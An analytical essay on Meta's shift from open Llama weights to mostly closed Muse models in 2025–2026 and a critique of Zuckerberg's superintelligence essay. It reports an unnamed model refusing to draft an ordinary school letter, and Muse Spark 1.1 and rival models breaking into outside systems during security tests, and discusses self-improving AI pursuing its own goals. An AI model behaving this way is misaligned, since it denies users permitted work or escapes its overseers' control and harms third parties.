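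Evans (2025), a technology analyst, took the letter to mean that Zuckerberg expects models to get much better but doubts that a single giant system will ever do everything. If no single system will, AI is less likely to concentrate power, and a company has less reason to fear opening any one model. But this reading is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg said on the call, where he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way".

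### Reorganisation, job cuts and LeCun's departure

On 19 August 2025 Wang divided Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups, Meta's fourth reorganisation of its AI work in six months according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Wang led TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), a small team that would train the largest models. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes the others as FAIR, the long-term research laboratory; a products group under Nat Friedman; and a group responsible for chips and data centres. Shengjia Zhao directed research as chief scientist.

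TBD Lab took charge of all Meta's large language models, including Llama, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*. Wang, who had reportedly been discussing a closed model the month before, now ran the team that would build Llama's successor, though Zuckerberg still had the final say.

In October Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in the unit. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that the cuts fell on FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, which was still hiring. TBD Lab had recently recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Meta confirmed the cuts to the Associated Press (*Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues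 to hire more*, 2025). Wang's memo said the company expected most of those affected to find other jobs at Meta.

These changes shifted influence from researchers who had been at Meta when it chose openness to recruits from laboratories that mostly kept their models closed. That may have made a closed model easier to propose. However, Meta said it made the cuts to move faster and reduce bureaucracy, and Zuckerberg had already said he preferred small teams, so the cuts would make sense even if nobody had been considering whether to release model weights.

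LeCun announced on 19 November that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. He was starting a company to continue his research on systems that understand the physical world, which he called Advanced Machine Intelligence, and he said Meta would be a partner (The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025)). He had been Meta's best-known advocate of openness and had once said that "the platform that will win will be the open one", so his departure could look like a protest against closing the models.

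The reasons LeCun gave for leaving concerned which kind of AI to build and who should direct the work. In a Financial Times interview published around the new year, he complained that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). He meant that they believed large language models would lead to superintelligence, which he did not. He also resented taking direction from Wang. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do", he said, according to The Decoder. Futurism reported that, by his account, Zuckerberg liked his research on world models, which learn how physical surroundings behave, but funded language models instead. LeCun's departure removed a prominent defender of open models from Meta, but it is poor evidence about why Meta closed one.

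### Avocado

By the end of 2025 Meta was developing two models, code-named Avocado and Mango, for release in the first half of 2026. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had postponed Avocado, the language model, from that month because it trailed models from Google and others in coding, reasoning and writing. According to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*, the newspaper also said Meta might temporarily license Google's Gemini to run its own products.

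Renting Gemini would have made Meta dependent on a competitor's closed model, which Zuckerberg said in 2024 must never happen. It would also have eased a temporary difficulty, and companies often accept short periods of dependence. Meta reportedly considered it, which suggests the company wanted a competitive assistant badly enough to compromise on a principle that served its own interests.

Also in March, Meta created an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, not Wang. An internal memo called the group "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Kahn wrote that many people saw it as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on Wang's laboratory.

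On 6 April, two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually offer versions of its new family of models under an open-source licence. Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to check that open versions would not add new safety risks. Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. Axios saw the plan as a way to keep developers interested while protecting the models that gave Meta an edge.

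Axios' sources also said that Wang saw OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly focused on governments and businesses, while Meta served consumers and could "democratize" AI. Meta argued that it reached more people than its rivals because it put AI into free apps such as WhatsApp. This is true, and for somebody who can't afford a subscription, free access may matter more than open weights. But OpenAI could say much the same of ChatGPT, and users of either company's apps still depend on that company.

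### The release of Muse Spark

Meta launched the model on 8 April 2026 as Muse Spark, which Capital Brief confirmed was Avocado. It was Meta's first reasoning model and came about fifteen months after DeepSeek's R1. It could take in text, images and speech. In its "contemplating" mode, several agents work on a problem in parallel and then combine their results. Meta called health one of the main reasons people turn to AI, and more than 1,000 physicians had helped it prepare training data on the subject.

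*Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected many of the test results. Muse Spark came fourth on an index of ten benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best rival | Who reported the Muse Spark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, ten benchmarks combined | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
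| Coding Index | 47 | 57 (GPT-5.4) | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | 39.9% | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level reasoning | 89.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta |
| CharXiv Reasoning, understanding charts | 86.4% | 82.8% (GPT-5.4) | Meta |
| HealthBench Hard, health questions | 42.8% | 40.1% (GPT-5.4) | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA, research on the web | 74.8% | 73.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Meta |

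All three first places in the table come from Meta's own figures, and Kahn reminded readers of the specially tuned models behind Llama 4's scores. Independent results still put Muse Spark close to the leaders, except in coding. Meta admitted that it lagged in coding and in long autonomous tasks.

Muse Spark used about 59 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to complete the Artificial Analysis index, roughly half as many as GPT-5.4 and little more than a third as many as Claude Opus 4.6. In its technical post, also called *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the training computation. It described Muse Spark as the first step towards larger models already in development.

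Anyone could use Muse Spark for free in the Meta AI app or on its website, and a few selected partners could try it through a private API. Over the following weeks it reached WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, according to a May update to Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). By then people could speak to it, point a phone camera at something and ask about it, or have it search Facebook Marketplace for second-hand goods. It was also beginning to appear on Meta's smart glasses in the United States and Canada. This was an early version of the personal assistant described in Zuckerberg's letter, run entirely by Meta.

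Meta did not publish the model's weights or disclose their number, the architecture or the training data. Its shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg, but investors had been waiting a year to see whether the new laboratory could produce a good model, so the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of the decision to withhold the weights.

### Which of Zuckerberg's reasons fit

Meta's launch announcement gave no reason for withholding the weights. Of the reasons Zuckerberg had listed for investors eight months earlier, model size applies least well to Muse Spark, which Meta described as "small and fast by design". Small models are the easiest for outside developers to run, and many developers would have found this one more useful than the largest Llama 3.1 model.

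Safety may be why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, but that doesn't follow from Zuckerberg's letter. The letter urged caution about superintelligence, while Muse Spark ranked fourth and Meta called it an early step. Axios' sources mentioned a safety check before any open release, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights, though Meta's own tests had found the model within safe margins as a closed product.

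The best explanation for Meta's decision to keep the model closed is that releasing it would have helped competitors. From the weights, rivals would have learned the architecture at once and could have studied how the model achieved so much with so few tokens, though they could not have learned the training data or methods. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding how it trains models, and the result was apparently more efficient than its competitors' work, so it had something to protect that it had not had with Llama 4.

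Rank alone doesn't explain the decision. Meta openly released its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, when that model was also close to the leading closed ones. By Zuckerberg's argument at the time, opening a fourth-place model would give nobody a large advantage, since customers could already get better ones elsewhere. By 2026, Meta was spending far more and had new people in charge of its models. Chinese companies had taken over much of Llama's role among developers, so a release would bring Meta less in return. Meta had also begun to offer an API. *Life After Llama* suggested that this positioned Meta to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. In April only selected partners were involved, so the income at stake was still prospective.

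A belief in spreading power would have favored releasing Muse Spark's weights. They would have been unusually valuable to outsiders because the model was small, near the frontier and made by an American company when the best open models were Chinese. If Zuckerberg still held that belief in April 2026, Meta's reasons for keeping the model closed outweighed it, though a sincere worry about safety could have been one of them.

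### What Meta promised, and what developers lost

Meta's announcement said only that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg was firmer, writing on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, that the Muse family would include "new open source models", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither statement specified a date, a licence or which model Meta would open. Meta could keep Zuckerberg's promise by releasing a few small models while keeping its flagship closed, which would match what Wang had indicated to Axios' sources. The Next Web (2026) noted that Meta was presenting the closure as temporary.

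*Life After Llama* reported that developers who had built on Llama were worried, and called Meta's retreat from open weights a significant loss to them. The Next Web expected them to examine the decision closely, since thousands of applications and research projects relied on Llama. Their existing models still worked and Meta could not take them back, but developers lost the prospect of a successor. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta was making good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but its next major model after Llama 4 was Muse Spark, launched a year later.

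The move to a closed model undid one of Llama's main attractions in the 2024 letter, that businesses could adopt it as a standard and Meta would keep improving it. A company that had done so could stay with an ageing model or pay to move to another developer's. It could not switch to Meta's newest model, even for a fee, unless Meta had chosen the company for the private preview.

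## August 2026: Zuckerberg's essay on superintelligence and the balance of power

Four months after Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Zuckerberg again argued against concentrated power. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that he signed on 10 August 2026, expanded on his Wall Street Journal article from two weeks earlier, which the Washington Examiner summarised in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). According to *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026), he published the essay then because he thought Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and wanted people to understand his values first.

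In July 2025 Zuckerberg had treated superintelligence as a reason to be careful about openness, but in August 2026 he presented wide distribution as the way to make superintelligence safe. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" other people discuss. He had told Patel much the same in April 2024, so he has voiced this fear both when Meta released its best model openly and after it stopped doing so.

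### Why he rejects a single benevolent superintelligence

Zuckerberg argues that no technology can satisfy opposing values at once, so any single superintelligence would have to favor some people's values over others'. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) quotes him calling one system aligned with everyone "literally impossible". He also argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check, as they do in a democracy. He concludes that the safest arrangement is for as many people and businesses as possible to have superintelligent agents that pursue their users' goals, preferably built by several laboratories whose models have different values.

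The first step is true but isn't enough to support his conclusion. A court can't satisfy both sides of a dispute either, yet people accept some courts as fair. A single superintelligence might likewise treat people tolerably without giving everyone what they want. The better objection to a single superintelligence, which Zuckerberg also makes, is that no other system could check it if it went wrong.

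Zuckerberg's comparison with democracy is also complicated by the fact, which he accepts, that democracies don't keep order by giving everyone equal force. As in 2024, he relies on defenders having more computing power than criminals, and he now adds that they will sometimes have better models. So he wants both a balance of power that favors individuals and a state stronger than any of them. To stop the state from abusing that strength, he relies mainly on private agents and on a principle that governments should restrict access only when they truly must.

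### Three thought experiments and the case they skip

Zuckerberg illustrates the argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. One person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, they could find and fix the systems' weaknesses. A lone business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, while an economy in which everyone had it would be more dynamic.

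Each experiment compares sole access with access for all. PPC Land pointed out that Zuckerberg skips the case in between, where everyone has access but some people have far more computing power. That case is the most likely, because a few companies own most AI chips and Zuckerberg himself writes that computing power will always be finite.

In court, the result depends on how much extra computing improves a legal argument. Suppose the merits of a case are even and one side's chance of winning is

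P = k^r / (k^r + 1)

where *k* is how many times more computing it has than its opponent, and *r* measures how strongly extra computing helps. A company with 100 times its opponent's computing wins 91% of the time if *r* is 0.5, but only 61% if *r* is 0.1. Nobody knows the value for superintelligent lawyers. It is probably low in a simple dispute, where both sides soon run out of good arguments, and higher in a commercial case with millions of documents. Even unequal lawyers could be an improvement for someone who can't afford one today, so a weaker version of Zuckerberg's conclusion survives.

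Security is different because a program has a limited number of flaws. A hospital with enough computing to find and fix all of them is safe from an attacker with a thousand times as much. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would end the search for flaws. Until then, a hospital with too little computing may miss some. If its software has 20 flaws and it finds each with a probability of 90%, it has an 88% chance of missing at least one, which a better-equipped attacker may find. At 99.9% per flaw, the chance falls to 2%. The hospital needs enough computing to check its own software, plus staff who install the fixes promptly.

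The business case has no such limit. A company that can run more copies of a model can develop more products and spend the profits on more computing. Giving every shop an excellent agent wouldn't prevent that, though customers might well benefit. Unequal computing weakens Zuckerberg's conclusion most in this thought experiment, and Meta is among the companies with the most computing. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, puts Meta's AI infrastructure at more than five gigawatts.

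The law professor Ellen Goodman's main objection to the essay concerns computing power. Zuckerberg wants Meta and others to relieve the scarcity by building more, which should lower the price but leaves the owners to decide who gets what. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, proposes rules like those that American law has long applied to telephone and cable networks. Cloud companies would have to serve customers without discriminating between them. They might also have to set aside some capacity in each data centre for schools, charities and local governments, and disclose how much computing power they control, who uses it and at what price. These rules fit Zuckerberg's principle of balancing power, but they would also limit Meta, and he proposes nothing like them.

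### The "most dangerous scenario"

Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", no matter how much a lab justifies this as responsible. His rivals had recently been holding models back. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reported that OpenAI was only then releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders, and that Anthropic had run a similar programme with Mythos.

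Zuckerberg condemns keeping a model from other people, which is different from keeping its weights secret. Anyone could use Muse Spark in Meta's app, so his criticism doesn't apply to Meta's decision in April, or to any model sold through an API. The essay's harshest criticism of secrecy is therefore not an argument for publishing weights.

They do apply to what Meta does with a model before releasing it. Every laboratory is the only user of a new model while testing it, and Zuckerberg sets no limit on how long that may last or how much work the model may do during that time. In January 2025 he doubted that Meta would soon offer outsiders an AI that could program like an engineer. If Meta used such a system privately for months to speed up its own research, it would be doing a milder version of what he warns against.

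Zuckerberg promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the criteria for releasing models. If a model fails a safety review, Meta will have a powerful model that nobody else can use, unless it also stops using the model itself or gives outsiders supervised access. He doesn't say which of these Meta would do.

The closest he comes is proposing that laboratories give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Government engineers could then repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. But this would give early access to only one outside party, the government, whose possible tyranny he discusses at length. He would also allow it "potentially some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. Because of this risk, Davidson and colleagues wanted several government bodies to share oversight of military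 abilities.

### Would adoption by billions show that alignment is solved?

Zuckerberg complains that most laboratories use alignment to enforce their own values. His example is an unnamed model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He instead defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits.

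Zuckerberg argues that people won't give sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust, and won't trust one that acts against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the problem of aligning agents with individuals' interests must have been solved.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but people often use things they don't trust because those things are free, convenient or hard to avoid. Meta has reason to know this, since billions of people use its apps every day even though a New Mexico court has held the company to be a public nuisance. Platformer attributes the ruling to the dangers Meta's platforms pose to children, and Goodman notes that the company is appealing.

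Users can also judge only what they notice. They will catch an agent that books the wrong flight, but perhaps not one that prefers a sponsor's hotel. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, raises this worry about free agents funded by advertising in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026). PPC Land searched Zuckerberg's essay and found no mention of advertising, which provides nearly all of Meta's revenue. Readers therefore can't tell whose goals the agent will serve when its user's interests and an advertiser's differ.

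A user's trust also doesn't protect anyone else. Austin asks what happens when people want to bully others or plan the oppression of a community. An agent that helped them would be well aligned by Zuckerberg's definition, except where a legal or safety limit stopped it. Meta could reliably enforce such limits only on the agents it hosts.

Billions of users would find many faults that a laboratory's testers miss, including rare ones, though some faults would be found only after causing harm. But people who use one agent learn less about a more capable successor than about that agent, and many of them would already depend on the first agent by the time the successor arrived.

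### How much computing should go to self-improvement?

Zuckerberg thinks that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing to this will fall behind. He also warns that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so have more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity that some can go to recursive self-improvement while the "significant majority" serves people's goals. PPC Land observed that he gives no figure for that majority and no way to verify it.

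A figure wouldn't be enough, because his own example shows that a majority of the chips need not be a majority of the intelligence. Let *f* be the share of computing that goes to self-improvement, and let *m* be how many times more intelligence the improved system gets from each chip than people's agents do. Its share of all the intelligence is then

S = f × m / (f × m + 1 − f)

| Share of computing given to self-improvement | Share of intelligence if everyone gets the gains at once (*m* = 1) | If people's agents are 10 times less efficient | If they are 100 times less efficient |
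|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 96% |

If Meta gave a tenth of its computing to such a system and kept a hundredfold gain for that system alone, people's agents would have only 8% of the intelligence on Meta's machines, compared with 90% if Meta passed the gain on immediately. How quickly a laboratory shares its improvements therefore matters most, and Zuckerberg sets no deadline for that. Sharing them with rivals as well would make it harder for one company to pull ahead, but Meta would be giving away the kind of lead that he thinks self-improvement produces.

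It is also unclear what counts as serving people's goals. In early 2025 Meta put most of its capital spending into its core business, which includes choosing adverts. Zuckerberg could say that choosing adverts benefits both users and advertisers. But if it counts, Meta could reach its "significant majority" without giving individuals much computing that they direct themselves.

Zuckerberg also writes that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" pursuing its own goals. That isn't true of the term as most people use it, since an AI can do research that humans assign and review. But if he means it, Meta plans to run an AI that sets its own goals and to rely on the rest of the world's AI to contain it. He says such a system isn't inherently harmful as long as people keep the greater power, and that laboratories should watch it carefully and coordinate if they see signs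 of harm.

### A hosted agent for everyone, and some weights "soon"

In the essay, Zuckerberg proposes an agent for individuals that would run on Meta's computers and work around the clock on its user's health, finances, career and hobbies. People could reach it through any device, including glasses. Meta promises a free version for billions of people. Those who want more computing would buy it through what Zuckerberg calls a dynamic auction, which he says would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people collectively find most valuable.

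An auction measures value by what people will pay. A parent might badly need an hour of computing to prepare a child's school appeal but have only $5, while a company that expects to earn $500 from the same hour can easily outbid them. Fixed prices have drawbacks too, such as queues at busy times and idle chips at night, when an auction might make computing very cheap. The system's fairness will depend heavily on what the free version can do, which Zuckerberg doesn't specify. Frazier (2026) reports in *Manifesto Destiny* that fewer than 3% of American households pay for AI, so nearly everyone would start with the free version. Austin adds that a third of the world's people have no internet access.

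Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a user's information. This would be a large change, because Meta's current policies let it train AI on nearly every interaction with its assistant, according to Axios, although it recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg compares the plan to WhatsApp's encryption, but WhatsApp only has to carry messages, whereas an agent has to read them. A private agent would need to run on the user's own device or in sealed hardware that Meta can't inspect. Outside experts could check whether Meta had achieved this, but even if it had, users would depend on Meta as their supplier.

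Zuckerberg calls open source a positive force and writes that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon". He says the timing reflects that Meta Superintelligence Labs is now up and running. He doesn't promise to open Meta's strongest model or limit how far the open ones may lag behind it. On the same day, Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

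Zuckerberg's main argument requires agents that can check each other, but not necessarily open weights, since agents hosted by Meta could also give everyone access to superintelligence. If one company can change billions of agents with a single update, however, they aren't independent in the way that citizens or businesses are. In an AI-assisted roundup of responses, Shimabukuro (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel comparing the arrangement to "home ownership in a company town". Open weights would help, because Meta can't alter a copy that somebody else runs. Zuckerberg doesn't make this argument, though it is probably the best case for open weights that follows from his essay.

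### What he asks of the government

Many of the essay's requests to the American government would help Meta.

| Request | Zuckerberg's reason | Effect on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Protect distillation | Models should be free to learn from whatever they can observe | Could learn from stronger rivals' models |
| Loosen restrictions on training data | Foreign developers face fewer of them | Cheaper training and perhaps a better position in copyright lawsuits |
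| Keep export controls on chips | They slow foreign laboratories | Weaker competition from Chinese open models |
| Avoid delaying releases; share checkpoints with the government instead | A month's delay could cost America its lead | Faster launches |
| Speed up data centres and power plants | China builds faster | Easier expansion |
| Don't restrict foreign open models | Restrictions would centralise AI | Mixed: it can study these models but must compete with them |

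Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, says the proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". He is right about most of them, though a policy that suits Meta can still be good.

Distillation is the clearest case of a practice both serving Meta's interests and spreading power. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories. According to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), the Trump administration has promised to crack down on it. Meta trailed the leading laboratories, and a laboratory in that position gains more from copying than it loses by being copied. But distillation also spreads power by helping small developers obtain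 some of a leading model's ability.

Meta's record on this is mixed. Until July 2024, its Llama licences banned distillation, which is hard to reconcile with a right to learn from anything one can observe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, but a company needs nobody's permission to distill its own model. A fairer test would be whether Meta lets its API customers train competing models on Muse's answers, which Zuckerberg doesn't address.

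Export controls are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument for a balance of power, because they concentrate computing in the United States and its allies. He defends them by arguing that democracies should lead. He evidently wants power balanced among people and companies, but not between the United States and China.

Of Zuckerberg's requests, his opposition to restricting foreign open models is the best evidence that he was acting on principle. Meta had some reasons of its own to oppose a ban, since it would have lost the chance to learn from those models and may have feared that restrictions would spread to its own releases. But a ban would also have removed the strongest alternatives to Meta's open models from the American market, and he argued against it when Meta could have asked for it.

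Frazier explains that Zuckerberg's plan would replace federal screening of up to a month before release with earlier and more flexible access for officials. Zuckerberg allows that taking longer over safety might be wise if America led by more than a few months. Otherwise he thinks delay is dangerous, because even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he justified releasing Llama partly by saying that any one model gave only a small, temporary advantage. If a two-month lead is now so valuable, Meta would, by his own estimate, give up far more by publishing a leading model's weights than it did with Llama 3.1.

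### Critics and sympathisers

Some critics thought Zuckerberg was worrying about the wrong danger. On 5 August, Meta had disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another organisation's systems during a security test. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to him two days later asking how it happened. Osmonbekov (2026) describes similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous AI, cited these break-ins to the Associated Press, Chan and Ortutay's news agency, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

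In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), Aguirre had already argued that once anyone widely released AI with general human-level ability, its guardrails would effectively be gone. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* promotes a later essay in which he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. If he is right, distributing them would leave people with less power, because people could not reliably direct them.

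Zuckerberg answers that many agents would check any one that misbehaved. That could work if the agents failed in different ways, but models from three companies had just done roughly the same thing, which suggests that rival systems can share a fault. The incidents are weaker evidence that agents would act against their users, since they occurred in tests of hacking ability and, in Meta's case, a testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open. But they show that leading laboratories had trouble containing models much less capable than a superintelligence. Zuckerberg doesn't mention Meta's incident in the essay. He says Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems, but not that OpenAI's models had caused the breach.

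Newton argues that Zuckerberg recasts AI safety as a question of who has power instead of whether anyone can control the systems. He also says the essay doesn't account for harms that society can't correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does partly address this risk. He admits that there is little history to show how likely biological attacks are, and he would restrict dangerous physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. This is more of an answer than he gave Patel in 2024. But he would change strategy only if "harmful examples" began to appear, and the first might be a pandemic. According to Newton, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a statement in July asking the government to develop ways to slow AI down.

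Other readers accepted the argument but distrusted Meta. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the campaign group Fight for the Future, said that Zuckerberg was right about open source and centralisation, and that people need open models to understand and resist attacks by AI. But he said in a statement from Fight for the Future (2026) that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, "even if it’s fully open source, then we will have lost". He suspects Meta of copying Google's approach to Android, the phone software that Google gives away while keeping control of important services built around it. Zuckerberg says he wants several laboratories with different values and opposes excluding foreign models, but neither position would stop Meta from tying its free models to services that only it controls.

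Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, agrees that superintelligence should be widely distributed to empower people. He doesn't trust Zuckerberg to distribute it, because he sees Meta's history as one of "consolidation and control". Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, is friendlier to the essay but has similar doubts. He notes that Facebook began letting users vote on some of its policies in 2009 but later stopped, and he thinks that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, has largely fallen short of expectations.

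Readers can't tell from the essay whether Meta will keep its promises, but some would be easier to break than others. Meta could later shrink the free version, weaken the private mode or change how its board reviews releases, but it could not take back a model whose weights it had published.

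## August to December 2026: smaller models open, the strongest closed

When Zuckerberg published his essay on 10 August, Meta said it would open a version of Muse Spark within weeks, eWeek reported. Just over nine weeks later, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it had built from Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model about ten weeks old. Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model by then, as Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and the stronger Muse Wonder on 12 October.

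### What Meta released

| Date in 2026 | Release | Number of weights | Status | How people get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 816 billion | Closed at launch | Meta's API and its coding agent, Muse Code |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | Download |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not disclosed | Closed | API |
| 8 September | Muse, a personal agent | (a product built on Muse Spark) | Closed | App, with a paid tier |
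| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Not disclosed | Closed | API and Muse Code, with Muse subscribers to follow |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | Not disclosed | Closed | Muse Code subscription |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion, 42 billion used at a time | Open, Muse Model License | Download, or through hosting companies |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Not disclosed | Closed | API |

Muse Glimmer has the most generous terms. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is an ordinary open-source software licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work if they keep its legal notices. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Glimmer runs on a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics card. At half a byte per weight, it takes up about 15 gigabytes. According to *Muse Glimmer*, an entry in the chip maker NVIDIA's catalogue, the model accepts text and images and can work without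 a network connection.

The Muse agent is the closest thing so far to the assistant Zuckerberg described in his 2025 letter. ArtistDirect's *Muse Loses Social-Media Handles to Meta AI* (2026) dates its launch to 8 September. The agent can fill in forms, book travel, send emails and negotiate for its user, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Meta said it would offer Muse Wonder first to the agent's paying subscribers and later use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) connects the launch to Meta's search for subscription income outside advertising. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that deciding whether to release a model would become trickier once the model was more of the product itself, as Muse Wonder is.

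Meta had also begun to sell developers access to its models. Muse Spark 1.1, announced on 9 July in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, was the first model on the new Meta Model API. Meta priced it far below its rivals. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists rivals' prices of $25, $30 and $50 per million output tokens, and quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". The *Muse Spark 1.3* entry in an online model directory lists that model at $4.25 per million output tokens and $1.25 per million input tokens.

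Cheap access can achieve some of what Meta wanted from Llama. It pushes down the price of AI and gives shops and developers affordable models, while Meta keeps the weights and what customers pay. Advertising revenue helps Meta afford these low prices, which a lab that depends on fees can't easily match for long.

Meta gets training data as well as revenue from its API. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* offers the same weights as Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, on condition that Meta may train on whatever the customer sends and receives. Output from Muse Spark 1.3 costs 21 times as much. Meta evidently values the data enough to give up a good deal of revenue for it. Releasing open weights therefore now means giving up data as well as sales, because Meta gets neither from people who run Muse Spark Open on their own machines.

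### Wang's reasons for keeping the best models closed

Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) summarised Wang's reasons as security and performance, and added that Meta still wants to offer good open models. Wang's statement describes a general practice, so it is firmer than Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, in which he asked only for care.

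Security may well be a real reason for withholding Muse Wonder Full. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that Meta could not rule out, in its own tests, that the model would reach a high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats without safeguards. Performance is harder to interpret. A model's strength is a reason to withhold it only if the strength is dangerous, which is already a security reason, or if Meta wants to keep the advantage. Wang may have been more specific than the summary.

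Neither reason explains well why Meta has kept some lesser models closed. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Muse Ember is a clearer case. Meta offers it through the API for $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the announcement, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), does not mention weights. Ember scores 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 20 points below Muse Wonder Full. Meta had already opened Muse Spark 1.2, so it is hard to believe that it considers Ember too dangerous to open.

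Size doesn't explain which models Meta opened either. On 12 October Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had opened a small model and kept its flagship closed. Three days later Meta opened a model with 816 billion weights, and in November it launched its smallest model as a closed one.

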